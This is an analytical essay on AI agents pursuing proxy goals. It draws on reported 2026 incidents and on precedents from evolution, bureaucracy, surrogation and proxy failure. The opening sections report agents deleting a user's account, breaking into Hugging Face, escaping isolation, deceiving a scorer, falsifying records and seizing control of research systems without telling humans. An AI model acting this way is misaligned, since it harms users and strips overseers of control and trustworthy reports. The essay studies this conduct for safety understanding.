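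Training may have contributed. Anthropic had built some impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the training for the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. A version trained with a wider range of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

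### How far the agents acted against their makers

An AI can act against its maker by causing side damage, removing an obstacle, defending its goal from change, or seeking harm for its own sake. The clearest example of side damage is the Opus 4.7 case, in which the model deleted a real user's account while searching for a name in what it thought was part of the exercise.

In the OpenAI incident, the agents were mainly removing obstacles. They deliberately broke into Hugging Face because its defences stood between them and information they wanted. OpenAI's isolation measures also stood in their way. The agents also acted against their maker by planning to deceive OpenAI's scorer, but they did this to succeed on the test, not to advance a wider plan.

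Neither company's case provides good evidence of agents defending a goal from retraining. The agents that falsified records did so to protect a score. Those that volunteered for risky experiments accepted the end of their own runs, which is the opposite of what one would expect from agents with a drive to survive. But an agent can defend its goal without such a drive, and METR did not look specifically for resistance to retraining in any of its 12 systematic searches.

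There is no sign that any of the models wanted to cause suffering. Some OpenAI agents avoided harm they thought unnecessary, and most of the Claude models stopped when a rerun made it clear enough that they should.

The agents' most direct action against an AI developer, taking high-level control of parts of OpenAI's research systems on July 19, is also the one with the least evidence about motive. METR's investigation covers events only up to July 13, and OpenAI describes what the agents did that day but not why.

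## Whether evolution and organisations offer a precedent

Researchers have only a few years of evidence about the goals AI agents pursue, and the records of the 2026 break-ins are incomplete. Agents with substitute goals have existed for much longer in nature and in human organisations. Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution as a warning about AI, and other writers point to employees who pursue a bad target.

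### Why selection favours substitute wants

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants, yet people mostly want other things, such as food, sex and status. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, attribute this to animals' incomplete understanding of how the world works. An agent that understood it fully would leave more descendants if descendants were all it wanted, because it could work out when to eat and whom to court. But nobody can learn by trial and error, within one lifetime, which nutrients lead to healthy births, and mutations can make a food taste a little better much more easily than they can build that knowledge into a brain.

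In the model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as eating food that is risky to reach. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. From imperfect signs of both, it forms an estimate δ of the difference p − q. Surviving is worth 1 to the agent and eating is worth y in itself, so it accepts when

y + δ > 0.

Selection adjusts y. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best value satisfies

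E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0.

The agent is undecided when δ = −y, so the condition means that eating and not eating should, on average, be equally good for survival in those cases. If the agent's estimates are already right in those cases, the best y is zero and the agent has no need to like food.

In one of their examples, q is always 1/3 and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent sees p exactly, but its impression of q is a random number unrelated to q. The best y is then 1/3. The table gives the chance of survival for this agent and for one that knows q.

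| | Wants only to survive | Also likes eating (y = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about q | 50% | 52.5% |
| Knows that q is 1/3 | 55.6% | 50% |

Liking food helps the ignorant agent but harms the informed one by making it eat regardless of the danger. A preference that makes up for missing knowledge can become a handicap once the agent has that knowledge, much as an exploration bonus stops helping a robot that can plan further ahead.

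How strongly an agent wants something need not match how important that thing is, because the strength of the want depends on how badly the agent would otherwise judge close cases. For example, people can put off blinking for only a few seconds. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is because people are unlikely ever to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

The same reasoning can explain why cashews on the table are harder to resist than cashews in the pantry. Our ancestors were often right when they judged a hunting trip too dangerous, because they could see the dangers, but often wrong when they expected food to stay plentiful, because a famine could still come the next year. Selection could therefore have favoured ancestors who relied largely on their own judgment about when to hunt, but found it painful to leave food within reach uneaten.

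These results show what selection would favour under the model's assumptions, not how any particular desire evolved. The main assumption is that the agent must interpret every kind of sign by the same rule. Real brains are more flexible, but they still can't have an accurate built-in rule for every situation.

### The beetle and the beer bottle

A substitute goal can fail completely when an animal's surroundings change. In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. They suggested that the colour of the glass and the light reflected from its small bumps attracted the males. Female jewel beetles are large, golden brown and covered in dimples, and the bottles had these features to a greater degree.

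WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) recounts a test in which the two biologists set out four bottles on open ground. Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles, and the biologists had to remove each one because none left on its own. Another male stayed on its bottle while ants bit its genitals. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz recalls finding pieces of many beetles around the more attractive bottles, where ants had dragged them off.

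WGBH adds that brewers removed the bumps to save the beetles, but this may be only a rumour. A change of bottle did not end the problem. Park rangers later saw dozens of male jewel beetles trying to mate with fluorescent orange road equipment.

This is a clean case because nothing suggests that the beetle has any idea of offspring. It follows a cue that used to lead to females, and it does not learn from failure. Only males seem to make such mistakes. Gwynne's explanation is that sperm takes little energy to produce, so an occasional error does a male little harm. On this account, selection refines a cue only to the extent that mistakes reduce reproductive success, and bottles are too recent to have affected the beetles' ancestors.

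### Did people abandon evolution's objective?

People, unlike beetles, can understand what selection favours. In *A lot of people want kids*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people mostly don't care about it. Men don't compete to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors, and most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. People compete for sex, fame and power instead, and when technology lets them have sex without reproducing, they use it.

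Yudkowsky and Soares think that wanting children, as many people do, is different from wanting to spread one's genes. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect nearly all parents would eventually accept it. If so, parents want healthy children, and genes matter to them only as the usual way of having them.

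Kaj Sotala replies that evolution never targeted genetic fitness, which measures how strongly selection favours a trait. In Sotala's example, a breeder likes pale moths and lets more of them reproduce, so each copy of the gene for paleness leaves 45 copies in the next generation, while each copy of the gene for darkness leaves 32.5. Paleness therefore has the higher fitness, but the breeder was selecting for pale moths, not for fitness. In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Dark moths did better in England when soot blackened its cities, and pale ones did better again when the air cleared.

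Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, so trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all put energy into wood that could have gone into fruit, so they leave fewer offspring.

Sotala also doubts that sex reliably led to reproductive success before contraception. Foragers have long limited their families by other means, including infanticide. During one period of fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Newborns die without care, so a desire for sex could never have been enough to pass on genes. Selection must also have favoured wanting children and caring for them, and most people still do both. In one 2022 survey, only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any.

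A reader objected that selection in the wild does not choose colours at random. Pale or dark moths spread when their colour helps them survive and reproduce, so reproduction is closer to being the target than either colour is. This seems right, and it weakens the comparison with a breeder. In response, Sotala accepts that a want keeps operating after its effects have changed, whatever it was selected for. But Sotala rejects the claim that human behaviour has become completely disconnected from what evolution selected for and that people should therefore expect the same of AI, because people still pursue much the same things as their ancestors, in different proportions.

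Contraception is good evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the second. It also shows that agents can learn what process shaped them without adopting its objective, and the argument about unintended goals in AI depends on this.

Birth rates don't settle the matter. According to figures Yudkowsky and Soares present, births in the most industrialised regions fell from roughly three or four per woman in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023, below the about 2.1 needed to keep a population steady. Most children in Europe and North America already survived to adulthood in 1950, so better survival can't explain the whole fall. The figures show that people with more money and better medicine than their ancestors are not using them to have as many children as they can, but we can't tell why from the figures alone. For example, a couple may want three children but be unable to afford a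 third.

Falling birth rates also don't show that the change will last. Suppose that 10% of women have three surviving children each, the other 90% average 1.8, and daughters always take after their mothers. After five generations, the first group would make up 59% of women. Real family size is far less heritable, so any such shift would be slower, but selection continues even when people use contraception.

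Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, notes that cultural forces seem to work against genetic fitness in modern societies. People copy a successful colleague's habits whether or not that colleague has children, so a way of life can spread even if its followers have few descendants.

### Opposing evolution or ignoring it

Someone who takes the pill to finish a degree wants sex and a degree, and would rather not have a baby now. She is not trying to keep her genes out of the next generation. Of the ways an AI might act against its maker, this is closest to side damage. Evolution has no wishes she could frustrate, and most people who use contraception are probably not thinking about evolution.

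People might well resist an attempt to correct what they want. If a doctor offered a drug that would make them want only to have as many descendants as possible, most would surely refuse, because they would stop caring about much of what they care about now. The barn painter that likes bright colours would reason the same way about retraining. But evolution changes a population over generations and cannot retrain an individual. Contraception is therefore a precedent for agents whose wants no longer match what selection favours, but not for agents that resist their makers' attempts to correct them.

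### When a rule or a measure becomes the goal

Members of an organisation can lose sight of what it wants, even though it states its goals and corrects its members. In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, the American sociologist Robert Merton described how officials come to treat rules as ends in themselves, a process now called goal displacement. An organisation needs officials who apply its rules reliably, so it trains and rewards them for doing so. They come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even in cases the rule-makers never foresaw. In those cases, the office becomes inefficient because of the same discipline that usually makes it efficient.

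Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Richard Byrd's American expedition over the South Pole. US officials refused him citizenship because his time in Antarctica with the expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence they required.

Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler studied a similar change, which they call surrogation, in experiments published in 2012 and 2013. For example, a manager who has to improve customer satisfaction may start to treat the survey score as if it were satisfaction. Participants in the experiments acted as managers of a firm with a strategy and measures of its success. They tended to choose whatever raised the measure, even when this worked against the strategy. The last row of the table shows results from a later experiment by Jeremiah Bentley.

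| What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay based on one measure | More surrogation |
| Pay based on several measures | Less than with one |
| Pay removed, or changed so that chasing the measure cost money | Surrogation persisted |
| Managers helped to select the strategy | Less surrogation |
| Managers only discussed the strategy | No similar reduction |
| Managers explained their decisions in words | Less surrogation |

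The third row is the most informative. A manager who wants only money should drop the measure when it stops paying. One who keeps pursuing it at a loss has either acquired a new goal or formed a habit. We can't tell which from the experiments, just as we can't tell from a language model's cheating rate. Choi and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that people faced with a hard question, such as whether a strategy is working, answer an easier one without noticing.

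Bentley's results suggest that beliefs can follow behaviour. People paid on one measure first changed their decisions to favour it, then came to believe it mattered more for the outcome than they had thought. In another study, managers showed surrogation when they merely saw a measure that was no more important to their pay than any other.

Surrogation is harder to recognise outside the laboratory. To meet sales targets, staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. Tayler and Michael Harris say that managers had come to treat the sales measure as the bank's strategy of building long-term relationships. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, blame excessive incentives. Employees who open fake accounts to earn a bonus may understand that the sales measure is not the strategy.

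### How far a measure points the wrong way

The economist George Baker showed in 2002 how to calculate the damage from a poor measure when workers simply respond to pay. Suppose a call centre employee can put effort into solving callers' problems and into keeping calls short. Each unit of effort is worth f₁ to the employer in the first task and f₂ in the second, and adds g₁ or g₂ points to the measure that determines pay. Each pair of numbers gives a direction, and distortion is the angle θ between them:

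cos θ = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (|f| |g|),

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the two arrows. Karwowski and colleagues use the same kind of angle to compare a proxy reward with the true one.

Suppose that f is (4, 3), that efforts a₁ and a₂ cost the worker (a₁² + a₂²)/2, and that there is no randomness. If the employer pays b per point, the worker chooses a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. The gain is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort.

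| Points for solving problems and for short calls | Angle | Best pay per point | Share of the greatest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 0° | 1 | 100% |
| 3 and 4 | 16° | 0.96 | 92% |
| 0 and 5 | 53° | 0.6 | 36% |

In the last row, the employee rushes every caller, but the firm still benefits from shorter calls as long as it doesn't pay too much for them. The gain is 4.5 at the best rate, falls to 2.5 if the firm pays 1 per point, and reaches zero at 1.2. Above that rate, the effort costs more than it is worth. If the angle were 90°, the best payment would be zero.

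A more distorted measure therefore calls for weaker incentives. According to John and colleagues, this is why so many firms pay fixed wages. They retell a case from Baker's paper in which the American manufacturer Lincoln Electric paid typists for each keystroke, and the typists apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key.

### Rats, cobras and the evidence for them

The Hanoi bounty is better documented than many stories of this kind. John and colleagues rely on a 2003 article by the historian Michael Vann. In this account, officials first paid professional rat catchers for whole corpses. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, they switched to offering the public one cent per tail. Some people then bred rats for their tails. When the officials ended the programme, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the number of rats surged. Officials could count tails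 but could not keep a continuous count of living rats, so the size of the surge is uncertain.

The evidence that people in Delhi bred cobras for a British bounty is much weaker. John and colleagues cite only a 2001 book by the economist Horst Siebert, published more than half a century after British rule ended. The story may be true, but it should count as an illustration, not evidence. The same goes for the Soviet factory that supposedly made millions of useless nails when its target was based on number, and one gigantic nail when its target was based on weight. John and colleagues call that story apocryphal.

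### One mechanism for brains, animals and firms?

John and colleagues argue that cases as different as these have a common cause, which they call proxy failure. In their terms, a regulator is anything that rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for some goal, such as a government, a peahen or part of a brain. Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are ways to raise it that don't serve the goal equally well. This can happen without anyone intending it, because selection also favours agents that raise the proxy in those ways.

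One of John and colleagues' animal cases is the opossum *Didelphis virginiana*. In 1920, a researcher watched 18 newborns reach their mother's pouch and compete there for 13 teats. If the race to the teats is a test of quality, the young can pass it by growing strong forelimbs at the expense of the rest of the body. John and colleagues also treat bursts of dopamine in the brain as a proxy for how valuable an action is. Addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain comes to overvalue taking them. This is a new interpretation of well-known facts about addiction.

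They don't claim that proxies always fail. A firm whose targets stray too far from what makes money may go bankrupt, and an animal that falls for too many false signals leaves fewer offspring. Where no such selection occurs, as in some public institutions, a bad proxy can last much longer.

Their article appeared with 20 comments, and several commentators question whether the examples have the goals that John and colleagues assign to them. Nonacs denies that the opossums' race and the peacock's tail are failures. If peahens prefer long tails, a peahen that chooses a long-tailed mate will have attractive sons, so the tail serves her goal well. Pernu similarly argues that addiction is a success for the dopamine system, and would prefer to describe everything as control systems without referring to goals. Bartlett thinks the article blurs the difference between choosing an action and selecting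 a trait.

John and colleagues reply that failure always depends on which regulator, agent and goal one chooses, and that no choice is the correct one. For example, what is good for each peacock may be bad for the population. They add that a control system's target is also a goal, and that choosing and selecting can have similar results without being the same process.

This reply is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any outcome is a failure for some goal and a success for another. This is less of a problem with AI systems, because developers can say at least roughly what they want before they see the result.

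Fernández-Dols raises a different objection, arguing that the trouble in Hanoi was the attempt to build an ideal France in Asia, with sewers that suited rats perfectly, rather than the count of dead rats. John and colleagues agree that some goals should be abandoned, but they don't agree that this makes proxies for difficult goals such as justice pointless.

The comments also led them to distinguish two kinds of failure. In closed proxy failure, optimisation makes the proxy worse. In open proxy failure, the proxy was poor to begin with or measures something else. Relying more on the proxy may help in an open case but usually does more damage in a closed one. Baker's call centre is an open case. Paying for short calls doesn't make the count a worse measure, and the loss comes entirely from rewarding something other than what the firm wants.

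### Competition without cheats

A whole profession can drift towards a proxy even if none of its members games it. Braganza describes a model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath in which laboratories compete on how much they publish. Less careful methods produce more papers, and successful laboratories pass their methods on to new laboratories. Careless methods therefore become the norm, even though no scientist changes methods in response to the incentive. This process resembles training more closely than a rat bounty does, because selection acts on practices regardless of motive.

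Braganza's own model adds people who care about the shared goal. Selection alone would push everyone into practices that serve only the proxy, but this motivation can stop the drift partway. The system then settles into a state that Braganza calls lock-in, where competition keeps people from pursuing the goal as far as they would like. Many scientists, for example, dislike the journal impact factor but can't ignore it.

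Yong, Groome and Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, extend this to the loss of variety. When competition on a proxy is intense, anyone who does things differently loses, so films, research and city centres come to resemble one another. They expect AI to speed this up, because recommendation systems learn from what people click and then show them more of it. Their examples are suggestive, but the paper doesn't measure whether variety has fallen or how much of any fall is due to proxies.

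### What carries over to trained machines

Nobody chose what evolution selects for, so it is a precedent only for models learning to pursue something other than what training rewards. Organisations are mainly a precedent for developers rewarding the wrong thing.

Developers also have much finer control over a model than evolution had over the beetles. Evolution shaped the beetles' cues over many generations, but it could not expose them to bottles in advance or reward them for flying past one. Developers can choose a model's training data and reward individual actions. When Shah and colleagues' agent hoarded shields, for example, the researchers could lengthen its training games. This control helps only with mistakes that developers foresee or notice.

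In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with domestication to answer Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition will select for selfish AI systems as it does for selfish animals. They point out that breeders can select for docility, and that people who develop and buy AI have reason to do the same. They accept that the precedent of wild animals would apply if AI systems reproduced without human supervision and competed to survive. But they leave aside the argument that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so the comparison with domestication doesn't answer it. A breeder can also be fairly sure that a dog isn't acting docile to pass a test, whereas some models produce explicit reasoning about their graders.

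Samuelson and Swinkels' model suggests another difference. Animals need substitute wants because they know little about what leads to descendants. A language model learns a great deal about the world from text before anyone rewards it, so this reason for giving it substitutes is weaker. But in the table above, the well-informed agent does best by wanting exactly what selection favours. For a trained model, that would be whatever the grader rewards, which matches what the developers want only if the grader has no flaws. The model of eating therefore gives some reason to expect well-informed AI systems to pursue whatever their graders reward, as the later versions of o3 did, instead of acquiring many separate wants. The comparison is loose because training stops long before it produces the best possible agent.

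The rat catchers and typists are less useful as a guide to what training creates, because they already wanted money, and the bounty and the piece rate only gave them a new way to earn it. Any goals a model has must come from its training. The managers who kept pursuing a measure after they were no longer paid for it are a closer parallel, although they too had already spent their lives being graded and measured.

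Organisations also depend on members who care about the real goal and tell somebody when a target is leading them away from it. Hardly any of the agents that attacked Hugging Face considered telling a human.
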